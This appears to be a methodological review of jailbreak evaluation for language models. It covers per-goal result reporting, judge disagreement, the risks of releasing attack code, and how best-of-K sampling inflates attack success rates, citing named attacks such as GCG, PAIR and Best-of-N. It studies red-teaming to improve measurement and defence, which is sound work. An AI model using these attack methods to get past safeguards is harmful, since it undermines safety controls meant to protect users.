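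Researchers who combine comparisons between attacks also need the verdict for each goal. In the earlier example, attack A succeeded on 34 of 50 goals and attack B on 28. If A succeeded on every goal that B did, A alone succeeded on six goals, and the exact paired test gives a *p* of 0.03. If their successes overlap as little as possible, A alone succeeded on 22 goals and B alone on 16, which gives a *p* of about 0.42. The success rates are the same in both cases, so a meta-analyst who has only those rates can't tell whether the evidence is strong or weak.

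Labels for the goals would also show whether studies used the same ones. Many papers take their goals from AdvBench, and the formula above assumes independent samples. If all three papers in the example used some of the same goals, the interval of 53% to 65% would be too narrow even without the other differences.

The code and everything it depends on, including the judge, need version numbers. Nguyen and colleagues ask authors to record the judge's version and instructions, how they processed its scores, and whether all judges assessed the same responses. Otherwise, two studies can name the same judge but use different versions, instructions or score processing.

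### Closed models that change

Dated model versions are the hardest of these records to make useful, because recording a closed model's version doesn't keep it available. *JailbreakBench* specifies versions such as GPT-4-0125-Preview, but a later researcher can repeat the test only while OpenAI still offers that version. Schwinn and colleagues point out that authors can't guarantee continued access, even when they report the version correctly.

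Changes to a company's models or filters also make old results hard to interpret. Chao and colleagues found that a popular handwritten jailbreak prompt called AIM succeeded on 90% of goals against the open model Vicuna but on none against OpenAI's models. They think OpenAI had probably blocked the prompt because it was so well known. Schwinn and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether a company has made the model itself more robust or only added a filter. An average of results from before and after such a change doesn't describe either version of the system.

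Schwinn and colleagues propose special research access, in which companies would keep fixed versions of their models available for a guaranteed period. They also want academics to work more on open models, whose files anyone can store. They acknowledge that open models may always lag behind the closed ones that most people use. Results on open models may therefore remain repeatable long after people have stopped using those models.

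Even tests of open models need careful records. Some chat templates insert the current date, which slightly changes the model's input when someone reruns the test on another day.

### Retesting defences

Schwinn and colleagues report that later attacks broke more than 50 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, most of them for older kinds of models such as image classifiers. Researchers on image classifiers responded with public leaderboards that tested defences in the same framework with predefined attacks, but excluded those that were hard to test, such as defences that relied on randomness. One of these leaderboards, RobustBench, supplied the code for the *JailbreakBench* website.

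The precedent applies only partly to language models. An attack on an image classifier clearly succeeds if the predicted label changes, and researchers can limit how far the attacker may alter the image. With language models, a judge has to decide whether the attack succeeded, and there is no natural limit on how the attacker may phrase a request.

Standard attacks on image classifiers could break almost any undefended model, so surviving them was some evidence of robustness. Automated attacks on language models are weaker and often fail where human attackers succeed. A defence at the top of a fixed leaderboard may therefore resist only the attacks on that leaderboard. Chao and colleagues standardise how people test defences but not how they implement attacks, because they expect attackers to adapt to each defence. This makes the test more realistic but allows attack implementations to differ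 again.

Independent retests may also be rarer for language models. Schwinn and colleagues expect that many researchers will lack the computing power or the incentive to break other people's defences. Runnable code saves days or weeks of work for anyone who wants to try, though it doesn't provide the incentive.

### AdversariaLLM as a shared harness

Even if every author released working code, each attack would still have its own prompts, judge, dependencies and log format, as Fang and colleagues note in their conference slides. A shared harness replaces these with common ones. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox by a group that includes Beyer, provides 12 attacks and a companion package, JudgeZoo, with 13 judges. Researchers can also use JudgeZoo on its own, and it warns them when their settings differ from those in the paper that introduced a judge.

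The toolbox stores all settings and the exact sequence of tokens that the model received at each step, which would reveal an inserted date. It also measures each attack's effort in queries, time and computation. It measures the effort of finding a prompt separately from that of sampling responses, because some attacks put nearly all their effort into the first and others into the second.

Some of its corrections change results considerably. Fixing how the software handles tokens raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same model weights, goals and attack. Earlier tests with the faulty code therefore understated the attack's strength and may have made defences look better than they were. Another fix made outputs more consistent when a model answers several requests at once, in a batch, to save time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the text produced in a batch matched the text produced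 for a single request in 19% of cases with the standard software and 71% with the new code.

A fault in a shared codebase can affect every paper that uses it. Beyer and colleagues found that the attack code in *HarmBench*, an earlier shared harness, often let through inputs that no user could type. A correction to a shared harness can reach all the researchers who use it, but results from before and after the correction are not comparable, so papers must also state which version they used.

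*AdversariaLLM* runs only open models and does not yet support defences added on to a model, such as SmoothLLM. Its results may still vary between types of hardware. Above all, it helps only if people use it. Beyer and colleagues say that most researchers still write their own code because shared toolboxes are inflexible, unreliable or too complicated, and because universities and conferences give little credit for maintaining them.

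### The dispute over releasing attack code

Code that lets researchers rerun an attack also lets other people use it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that easier reproduction may make misuse easier. The risk goes beyond the original paper, because someone with little skill can use a working program to produce new prompts for new requests and new models.

Saved responses carry a different risk, because some contain harmful material. Chu and colleagues found 1,803 responses in the public repository of *JailbreakBench*, 940 of them marked as successful attacks. The responses included phishing instructions and defamatory articles in plain text, with no warning or access restrictions. Only 6% of the 31 benchmarks had ethical guidance in their repositories, though many of the papers discussed ethics.

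Chao and colleagues considered these risks and shared their material with leading AI companies before releasing it. They argue that the code for most attacks was already public, that people could find most of the information in the responses with a search engine, and that developers can train safer models on the stored prompts. These arguments were reasonable in 2024 for old attacks and a set of 100 requests. But the argument about public code doesn't apply to unpublished attacks, and the one about search engines becomes weaker as models become able to give help that a search engine can't.

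A warning would remind well-meaning users to be careful, but it wouldn't stop anyone else. Restricting access might stop others, but it would make the work somewhat less open. Much of the checking described above does not require the most dangerous material, as the table shows. The risk ratings are rough judgements that depend on the goals and the target model.

| Material | What others can do with it | Likely misuse risk |
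|---|---|---|
| Verdict for each goal, settings and model versions | Compute intervals, compare attacks on the same goals, combine studies | Very low |
| Judge code and instructions | Check how the study scored responses | Low |
| Saved responses | Apply another judge or collect human labels | Low to high, depending on the content |
| Attack prompts | Repeat the test on the same model | Moderate to high until developers fix the weakness |
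| Attack code | Test new models and defences, find errors in the implementation | Highest |

Authors could publish the first two openly and give the rest to researchers who identify themselves and agree to conditions. They could also delay the release of prompts until developers have had time to respond, or let an independent group rerun the attack and publish only the verdicts. Each option excludes some people who might have found a mistake. Someone also has to run controlled access and decide who qualifies, which may favour researchers at well-known institutions.

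Researchers could also test attacks on something harmless. Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to hide a key and counting an attack as successful if the model reveals it. Researchers could then share everything, and they wouldn't need a judge to decide what counts as harmful. But a method that extracts a key may not work on a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, and Schwinn and colleagues accept that simplified tests could miss weaknesses in real systems. Such a test is better for comparing search methods than for estimating how often an attack obtains harmful answers.

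The argument for withholding code is strongest for a new attack on a widely used model with dangerous capabilities, and much weaker for an old attack whose code is already public. Neither situation justifies withholding the verdicts for each goal, which contain no harmful text and are enough for others to recompute the success rate and its confidence interval.

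## Does the choice of judge change which attack looks strongest?

Published comparisons show that weak judges, especially keyword lists, can rank the wrong attack first. There is less evidence on better judges, because few studies have human labels for every attack they rank. Defenders of a single shared judge accept that it may get success rates wrong but expect it to rank attacks correctly, which would let a benchmark use one fixed judge to compare attacks.

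### A published success rate of 43%

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* but got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. The original paper printed the beginning of an answer that looked like dangerous instructions, but the full answers in the retest contained nothing usable. The same team recall in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024) that the claim had excited them before they tested it.

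Souly and colleagues list the original paper among those that relied on human judgement, so an automated judge was probably not the cause. They also list it among those that counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success, and people who apply that rule will pass useless answers too. The retest used new responses from a closed model, so it doesn't prove that the original answers were equally useless.

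Souly and colleagues then tested whether judges rank attacks as people do. They ran 17 attacks on four models with 60 harmful requests, and five paid annotators rated how far each response fulfilled the request. This produced 1,361 rated responses, or about 80 per attack. For each judge, Souly and colleagues compared its ranking of the attacks with the human one, using Spearman's rank correlation:

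$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

Here *k* is the number of attacks and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between the two ranks of attack *i*. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The table also shows how far each judge's average score was above or below the human average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation with people |
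|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Prompted model, checks only for refusal | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| Prompted model, checks for a category of harm (PICT) | +0.23 | 0.10 |
| Prompted model, rates harm (GPT-4 Judge) | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| Prompted model from the PAIR attack | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| *HarmBench* classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted | +0.01 | 0.85 |
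| StrongREJECT, trained classifier | −0.02 | 0.90 |

With 17 attacks, a correlation below almost 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The first six judges therefore gave little or no reliable information about which attacks people would rate highest. The other three ranked the attacks much as people did, and the differences between them are too small to matter. Of those three, only the *HarmBench* classifier comes from outside the team that ran the test.

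Souly and colleagues attribute the poor rankings to the tendency of attacks that get past a model's safety training to also make it less capable, an effect they confirmed in two further experiments. A judge that checks only for refusals can therefore give its highest scores to the attacks that reduce the model's capability most.

The addition of Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed, may have strengthened this effect. Souly and colleagues added it because few attacks worked on the first three models. Dolphin often answers harmful requests even without an attack, so differences between attacks on it probably reflect how much each one damages the answers more than how well it gets past safeguards.

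### From first place to last

Nguyen and colleagues compared judges again in October 2026, using a keyword list, the classifier trained on human preferences, and Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT instructions. They tested their eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, so each average below covers 150 pairs of a goal and a model.

| Attack | Keyword list | Trained classifier | Prompted Qwen3-30B |
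|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context examples (ICA) | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The translation attack ranks first under two judges and last under the third. The persuasion attack ranks first under the prompted judge but seventh of eight under the keyword list. The rank correlation between those two judges is about −0.45, or about −0.2 without the translation attack. These figures are rough because there are only eight attacks, but they are far from close agreement.

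The judges also can't be ranked from lenient to strict. The classifier gives the translation attack a much higher success rate than the prompted judge does, but it counts no successes for DeepInception, where the prompted judge counts 56. The keyword list isn't always the most lenient either. On Vicuna, the prompted judge counted the persuasion attack as successful on all 50 goals, while the keyword list counted 46.

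Part of the disagreement comes from how Nguyen and colleagues chose the responses. Four of the attacks (translation, persuasion, PAIR and rewriting) produced several candidates per goal. Under the keyword list, an attack succeeded on a goal if any candidate lacked a refusal phrase. The classifier judged one candidate picked by a separate model, and the prompted judge's result was its highest score for any candidate. The three verdicts on a goal may therefore rest on different responses.

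The other four attacks had only one final response per goal, so this explanation doesn't apply to them. Among these, GCG had 32 successes and DeepInception had none under the classifier, but under the prompted judge GCG had 40 and DeepInception had 56. Chance could account for much of the gap under the prompted judge, so the reversal is less certain than it would seem from the classifier's verdicts alone.

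The study also has no human reference labels, apart from informal checks. The translated-back requests on Vicuna support the low rate for translation, but no comparable evidence shows whether persuasion should rank first. Qwen3-30B both wrote the persuasion prompts and judged the results, which could have favoured that attack. It also guided PAIR, which ranked only sixth, so sharing a model with the judge doesn't guarantee a high rank. Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment once and claim no statistical significance.

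### Human labels for flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026, reports a reversal in attack rankings based on human labels. Its five attack settings were plain requests sent repeatedly, GCG, a judge-guided version of GCG, PAIR, and Best-of-N, which makes many slightly altered attempts. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision.

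That result depends on the assumption that the judge flagged only one response per goal. The paper shows that if Best-of-N produces several flagged responses for a goal, the chance that at least one is truly harmful rises. The correction also leaves out successes that the judge missed. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Best-of-N did not deserve first place, but weaker evidence that it deserved last place.

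The paper is best known for claiming that judges do little better than chance. It compared four judges (Aegis-Guard, the *HarmBench* classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) with people on 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for each pair of attack and target model. On plain requests, the *HarmBench* classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% for responses from Llama 3.1 8B, and 58% for those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

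A different cut-off would not have helped much. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also measured how often JailJudge scores a harmful response higher than a harmless one. Random scores would do this 50% of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge did it 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

These accuracies apply only to an unusually difficult group of responses. People saw a response only if the trained StrongREJECT classifier had already flagged it as harmful. This filter removed most of the plain refusals, which almost any judge classifies correctly, and kept the harmless responses that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

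Suppose an attack study has 1,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. A filter flags 90 harmful and 90 harmless ones. Another judge correctly labels half of these 180 responses and 800 of the other 820, so its accuracy is 50% on the flagged responses and 89% on the full set. The 89% figure shows how the judge performs in an ordinary study, but the labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cannot provide a figure of this kind.

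The flagged responses still matter because they make up a reported success rate. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) as harmful, even though their rule accepted partial compliance. So the StrongREJECT classifier, which had the highest rank correlation in 2024, was wrong about nearly four in five of the responses it flagged here.

An accurate judge can have low precision when successes are very rare. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, and a judge recognises 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless ones as harmful, only about 23% of the responses it flags are harmful. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per goal, which gave the filter many chances to flag a harmless response.

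Some figures in *A Coin Flip for Safety* contradict each other. The abstract gives 6,642 labels, which matches the total from the two sources of labels, but a later passage gives 6,442. The paper also swaps two percentages, describing the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the set and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The judges' average accuracy before the removal of difficult requests is 57% in the text and 53% in a caption. None of these errors changes the main finding, and the paper provides its data so readers can check.

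### The same responses with other judges

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) avoids the filter by using all 596 responses that the *HarmBench* developers collected to validate their classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and by majority vote about 270 were harmful, a true rate of 45%. Gao compared the classifier with three small open chat models, all given the same short instructions.

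The first two columns of results below are Gao's, and the last two are calculated from those. The final column shows how large a true 20-point gap between two attacks would appear if the judge had the same error rates for both.

| Judge | Precision | True positive rate | Measured success rate | A 20-point gap appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HarmBench* classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 16 points |
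| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 10 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 3 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 1 point |

The measured success rate for the same text ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The two Qwen models rarely count a failed attack as a success, but they miss so many real successes that even a large difference between attacks would be indistinguishable from noise in a normal study. If a paper reported only precision, these two would look like the best of the four judges.

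Gao's results show how much the measured success rate can change with the judge, but they don't include a ranking of attacks. The prompted judges were also weak by current standards, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so better prompting might have caught some of the successes they missed. The *HarmBench* classifier had an advantage because the test used its developers' own data. It agreed with people on 90% of these responses, compared with 78% in the test by Chao and colleagues.

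Mu tested six stronger judges in September 2026. Five used the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, so differences between those five come from their instructions and scoring. One set of 400 labelled responses covered five attacks on four models, and another set of 330, which contained no refusals, covered eight attacks on one model. JADES, which scores parts of a request separately, correctly classified 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT was next, with 89.5% and 93.0%.

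JADES's developers built the first set, and the team behind another judge, JailMeter, built the second, so each set may reflect its makers' idea of success, as Mu acknowledges. JADES did best on both, which makes it less likely that its lead comes only from its own developers' labels.

People counted 22% of the responses in the second set as successes. Mu's figures imply success rates of about 23% for JADES, 24% for StrongREJECT and 26% for the *JailbreakBench* judge. These rates are close, yet the *JailbreakBench* judge got 48 individual verdicts wrong. It counted about 30 failures as successes and about 18 successes as failures, so its errors largely cancelled out. They may not cancel out within each attack, so the judge could still rank two attacks wrongly.

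Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *When Scanners Lie* that the best judge depends on the attack. They examined Garak, an open-source program that runs many attacks on a model and reports a success rate for each type. They ran 25 types of attack on three models, collected 23,000 responses, and compared Garak's own checks, most of them fixed rules, with verdicts by the language model Grok-4.1.

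Grok-4.1 and Garak's checks disagreed on more than 5% of the responses for 22 of the 25 types, and on more than half for six. Erez and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 as the reference for those 22 types. Grok-4.1 matched it on 89% of responses and Garak's checks matched it on 72%.

Grok-4.1 was the most accurate judge on average, but not for every attack. For the DAN jailbreak prompts, it was right 92% of the time, ahead of Garak's checks (66%) and two other judge models. For the TAP attack, it was right 75% of the time and came last of the four, while Phi-4 reached 94%. If a benchmark adopted Grok-4.1 because of its average accuracy, the benchmark's attack success rates would be less reliable for TAP than for DAN.

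Using GPT-5.2 as the reference weakens this evidence, because a judge may make the same mistakes as GPT-5.2. To check GPT-5.2's labels, one of the researchers labelled 200 responses and agreed with it on 93%. Most of the 14 disagreements were false successes, concentrated in a few types of attack. Garak also tests for problems other than harmful answers, such as invented software packages, so not all of its 25 attack types are comparable with the attacks in jailbreak papers.

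### Disagreements about the definition of success

Two judges can disagree without either being wrong, but counting a refusal as a successful attack is an error under any sensible definition. Wan and colleagues had eight judges assess 1,040 responses to the GCG attack and compared the verdicts with one person's labels. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 34 responses from Llama 3 that the annotator had labeled unsuccessful, and 32 of these were refusals according to the keyword list. Most declined requests about bombs or weapons and mentioned them in the refusal.

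The same filter also missed 35 real successes. In 23 of them, the request was for misinformation, which the filter has no category for. The filter worked as designed, but it didn't suit a study that counts fake news as harmful, and making it more accurate within its existing categories wouldn't fix that.

Researchers can also change the attack success rate after the judge has rated the responses, by moving the cut-off for success. One prompted judge used by Wan and colleagues rated responses from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Another judge rated from 0 to 10, and changing its cut-off had little effect because it gave mostly 0s and 10s.

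In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, the definition of success affected the measured success rate but not the conclusion. The study compared plain-text inputs with decoy inputs by having four judges score the same stored responses from 40 test conditions. The judges differed on whether to count an answer that reproduced the structure of an attack without its harmful content. The same kind of input still led to more successes under all four, and the difference was statistically significant under each judge.

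In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the translation attack's ranking depends on the definition of success. It is one of the strongest attacks if success means avoiding a refusal, but close to worthless if success means getting a useful answer.

Human labels can show whether judges disagree because of errors or because they use different definitions of success, if annotators label each response under both definitions. A judge that closely matches the human labels under only one definition is using that definition, while one that matches neither set is making errors. For DeepInception, which wraps requests in fiction, these labels would show whether the classifier's zero was a mistake or the result of a strict standard for fictional answers.

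### Whether several judges help

*ShallowDefend* reports its results under more than one judge to avoid relying on a single one. If the conclusion changes with the judge, readers know that it is fragile. Combining the verdicts into one is less useful than it appears, because judges tend to make the same mistakes.

Erez and colleagues took a majority vote of three judge models with accuracies of 85.3%, 82.0% and 89.3%. If their errors had been unrelated, at least two of the three would have been right with a probability of

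$$0.625+0.075+0.137+0.108\approx 0.94$$

The first term is the probability that all three judges are right, and the others are the probabilities that exactly one is wrong. The actual majority vote was right only 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than the best single judge but more often than the other two. Voting may still be sensible for someone who doesn't know which judge is best.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found a stronger form of the same problem. It tested each judge on the responses that all the other judges got wrong. On these responses, one judge's accuracy was 17%, compared with 54% overall, another's was 30%, compared with 59%, and a third's was 23%, compared with 51%. For some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong.

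Agreement among judges was much more reliable in the study by Wan and colleagues, which used unfiltered responses. All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses. One of them, Llama Guard 3, missed only three of the successes the annotator identified, so at most three of those 918 rejections were wrong. Most of the 918 were probably easy cases, such as plain refusals.

Disagreement between judges can guide human labelling. The eight judges disagreed on only 112 responses, which contained 39 of the 48 successes that the annotator found. At one minute per response, a person could read these 112 responses in under two hours, compared with more than 17 hours for the full set. Nguyen and colleagues advise also labelling a representative sample, which would catch errors that all the judges share.

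### When the ranking survives

Two attacks may differ so much in success rate that no plausible judge could reverse their ranking. Wan and colleagues compared GCG with refusal-direction ablation, which alters the model itself. Ablation led by 58 to 91 percentage points under all eight judges, including the keyword list and the moderation filter.

The order of the two target models was less stable across judges. Under GCG, the annotator found almost the same success rate for Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%). The *HarmBench* classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9%, while the moderation filter made Llama 3 look more vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5%. Only the difference under the moderation filter remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it came largely from refusals that the filter had flagged.

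How large a lead must be depends on how much the judge's error rates vary between attacks. If its true positive rate always lies between *t*<sub>lo</sub> and *t*<sub>hi</sub> and its false positive rate between *f*<sub>lo</sub> and *f*<sub>hi</sub>, attack A will rank above attack B, apart from chance, whenever

$$t_{lo}\,p_A+f_{lo}(1-p_A) > t_{hi}\,p_B+f_{hi}(1-p_B)$$

The left side is the lowest rate the judge could give A, and the right side is the highest it could give B. Suppose B truly succeeds on 40% of goals, the judge's true positive rate varies from 85% to 95%, and its false positive rate varies from 5% to 15%. A is then guaranteed to rank above B if it truly succeeds on at least 53% of goals, a lead of 13 points. If the false positive rate can reach 30%, the threshold rises to 64%, a lead of 24 points.

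This is the worst case, and the ranking will often stay the same even when the lead is smaller. But papers on new attacks frequently claim improvements of less than 13 points. Researchers also can't use the formula unless they know how much the error rates vary, which requires human labels for the attacks being compared.

An experiment to settle whether the choice among good judges changes which attack looks strongest would extend the one by Souly and colleagues to current models and attacks. It could use eight attacks, four target models and 100 goals, with one response for each combination, and every judge would score the same 3,200 saved responses. Three annotators would label all the responses, including those that every judge rejected, without knowing which attack had produced each one. They would record separately whether the model tried to comply and whether the answer was useful.

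At the pace and pay assumed earlier, this would take 160 hours and cost $4,400, or about twice as much if the second question doubled the time. For each definition, the researchers would find the pairs of attacks that clearly differ according to human ratings, then count how many of those pairs each judge ranks in the opposite order. With 100 goals per model, they could detect large reversals but not rank attacks that are nearly equal.

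If a judge reversed none of the clear pairs, researchers could reasonably use it alone to rank those attacks under that definition. If even the best judges reversed several, researchers would need new labels for each comparison, even with a shared judge. Some of the attacks should be newer than the judges, because a benchmark that fixes its judge today will later apply it to attacks whose typical failures nobody has seen.

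## When do two success rates measure the same thing?

Two attack success rates aren't comparable if one attack had several hundred attempts per goal and the other had one, even if human labels make each rate accurate and both have confidence intervals. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. That comparison would still be unfair if a larger trial measured both figures more precisely.

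### The best of 392 responses against one

Their main example is *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2023) reported success rates against the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 of 89% for their own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers drew eight responses under each of 49 decoding configurations, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed that one. For GCG, they drew one response per goal, using the prompt the attack's search had reached after 500 steps.

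If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful and the responses are independent, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{392}\approx 0.98$$

By the same formula, a chance of about 0.56% per response would be enough to reach 89%. The two published rates therefore can't settle which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would count GCG as successful if any of 392 prompts from its 500 search steps worked.

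They also reran part of the original experiment on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, using 100 requests and drawing 49 responses to each request under each configuration. The one-shot rate stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the responses more varied. Settings that produced more varied responses lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and even a small chance often produces at least one success in 49 attempts.

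Suppose an attack always succeeds on 20 of 100 goals and never succeeds on the other 80. Its one-shot and best-of-49 success rates are then both 20%. If it instead always succeeds on 16 goals and succeeds 5% of the time on each of the other 84, its one-shot rate is still about 20%, but its best-of-49 rate is about 93%.

### Repeating the plain request

An attack with many attempts may look effective only because the baseline had fewer. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Junjie Chu and colleagues, 2024) gave each of 17 attacks about 50 attempts per goal but sent the plain requests, with no attack, only once. On Llama 2 7B, 31% of the plain requests succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to that model 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of them got at least one response that was judged a success. The best of the 17 attacks scored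 88% on this model, and most of the others scored less than 60%.

The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the small gap between them is weak evidence of a real difference. A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high and can produce erratic text that a judge may misclassify. The requests are the same 160 as in the first section, and many of them involve nothing clearly forbidden. The 83% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Llama 2 gives harmful answers, but it does show how much repetition can raise a baseline's success rate.

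Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on 50 AdvBench requests, using their software's default temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, the success rate for Llama 2 7B was 0% under all three of their judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 50% under the prompted Qwen3 judge, 80% under the trained classifier and 100% under the keyword list, which also counted incoherent text as a success. One of the researchers, working without written criteria, read responses and estimated a rate of about 42%.

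A 0% success rate with one response per request is compatible with a 50% rate when each request gets 100 responses and one success is enough. If all requests were equally hard, the 50% rate would imply that each response had about a 0.7% chance of success. A test with one response to each of 50 requests would then find no successes about 71% of the time.

None of the eight attacks in the same study exceeded 30% on Llama 2 under the Qwen3 judge. Plain requests repeated 100 times therefore scored higher than every attack, but this comparison is unfair to the attacks, which drew at most 25 responses per goal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing plain requests both once and with as many attempts as the attack had. The difference between those two baselines is the gain from repetition, and any gain the attack shows over the repeated baseline comes from changing the request.

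The extra successes from repeated sampling may be harmful answers that safety training made rare but did not eliminate, or they may be nonsense that judges accept. The 42% estimate favours the first explanation, but it depends on one person's impression.

### Any of K or all of K

A best-of-K rate describes someone who needs only one success. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, propose a consistency measure that counts a prompt only if all K evaluations find a harmful response. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the two rates are

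$$\text{any of }K=1-(1-p)^K,\qquad \text{all of }K=p^K$$

For an attack that works half the time on every goal, the results with five attempts are very different:

| Rate | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 50% | How often does a single attempt work? |
| Any of five | 97% | How often does someone who can retry get at least one harmful answer? |
| All of five | 3% | How often does the attack work every time? |

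A company deciding whether to release a model to the public needs the any-of-K rate, because users can ask again. A model that complies with a harmful request half the time would have an all-of-five rate of about 3%, which would look reassuring. The all-of-K rate is more useful for choosing prompts for a fixed test set, since prompts that work only occasionally make results vary between runs.

Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on five open models, with two versions of Llama Guard as judges. Raising K from one to ten lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, with PAIR, for example, falling from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, however.

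When the judge's temperature was zero, however, the rates didn't fall at all. The drop therefore came from the judge changing its verdicts, not from attacks that worked only some of the time. The difference was largest for an attack called Crescendo, whose all-of-ten rate was 86% with the judge at temperature zero and 32% at temperature one. The experiment mainly measured the judge's consistency, although the formula *p<sup>K</sup>* in the paper's appendix describes the attack's consistency.

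Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that relying on a single verdict inflates success rates, but random variation alone doesn't have this effect. If a judge calls a borderline response harmful half the time, a single verdict will count about half of these responses as successes. A rule that requires ten harmful verdicts in a row will count about one in a thousand. Even a response that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time would pass only 35% of the time. The stricter rule removes many random false successes, but it also removes real ones, and it keeps any mistake that the judge makes every time.

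The size of the test is also unclear. The results section mentions ten prompts, but the intervals in the appendix are calculated from 1,000 prompts with five runs each. The prompts came from *JailbreakBench*, which has only 100 harmful requests. With ten prompts and five runs each, the 95% interval for PAIR's 96% success rate would be about 87% to 99%, and would probably be wider after allowing for the similarity of responses to the same request.

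### When some goals are harder than others

The formulas for any-of-K and all-of-K apply to one goal at a time. Using the average success rate in them gives the wrong answer when some goals are harder than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method that accounts for these differences and predicts success rates for many attempts from a test with only a few.

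SABER gives each goal its own chance of success per response, *θ*, and assumes that these chances follow a Beta distribution. This distribution covers values between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on two positive numbers, *α* and *β*, and its mean is *α*/(*α* + *β*). For example, Beta(1, 9) has a mean of 10%, with many goals close to zero and a few that succeed often.

For a goal with chance *θ*, the probability that ten responses all fail is (1 − *θ*)<sup>10</sup>. Averaging this over the Beta(1, 9) distribution, whose density is 9(1 − *θ*)<sup>8</sup>, gives a best-of-10 rate of

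$$1-\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^{10}\,9(1-\theta)^{8}\,d\theta=1-\frac{9}{19}\approx 0.53$$

If every goal had the same 10% chance of success per attempt, the rate of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. The rate is lower when the chances vary between goals but still average 10%, because further attempts on an easy goal add nothing after the first success, while attacks on the hardest goals rarely succeed even in ten attempts.

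For any *α*, *β* and K, the formula is

$$\text{any of }K=1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+K)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+K)}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When K is large, the share of goals that have not yet succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion to *K*<sup>−*α*</sup>. A larger *α* therefore means that further attempts remove the remaining goals faster. One passage in the paper states this relationship the wrong way round.

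To use the method, researchers draw perhaps 100 responses per goal and count the successes. They then find the values of *α* and *β* that make these counts most likely. The version that Feng, Liu and colleagues mainly use starts from the measured rate for *n* attempts and extrapolates to *N*:

$$\text{any of }N\approx 1-(1-\text{any of }n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

They tested SABER on 159 *HarmBench* requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges, for 12 combinations in total. For each combination, they drew 10,000 responses per request to establish the reference rates. Using 100 responses per request, SABER predicted the best-of-1,000 rate with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, averaged over the paper's individual results. The paper's introduction gives 1.25.

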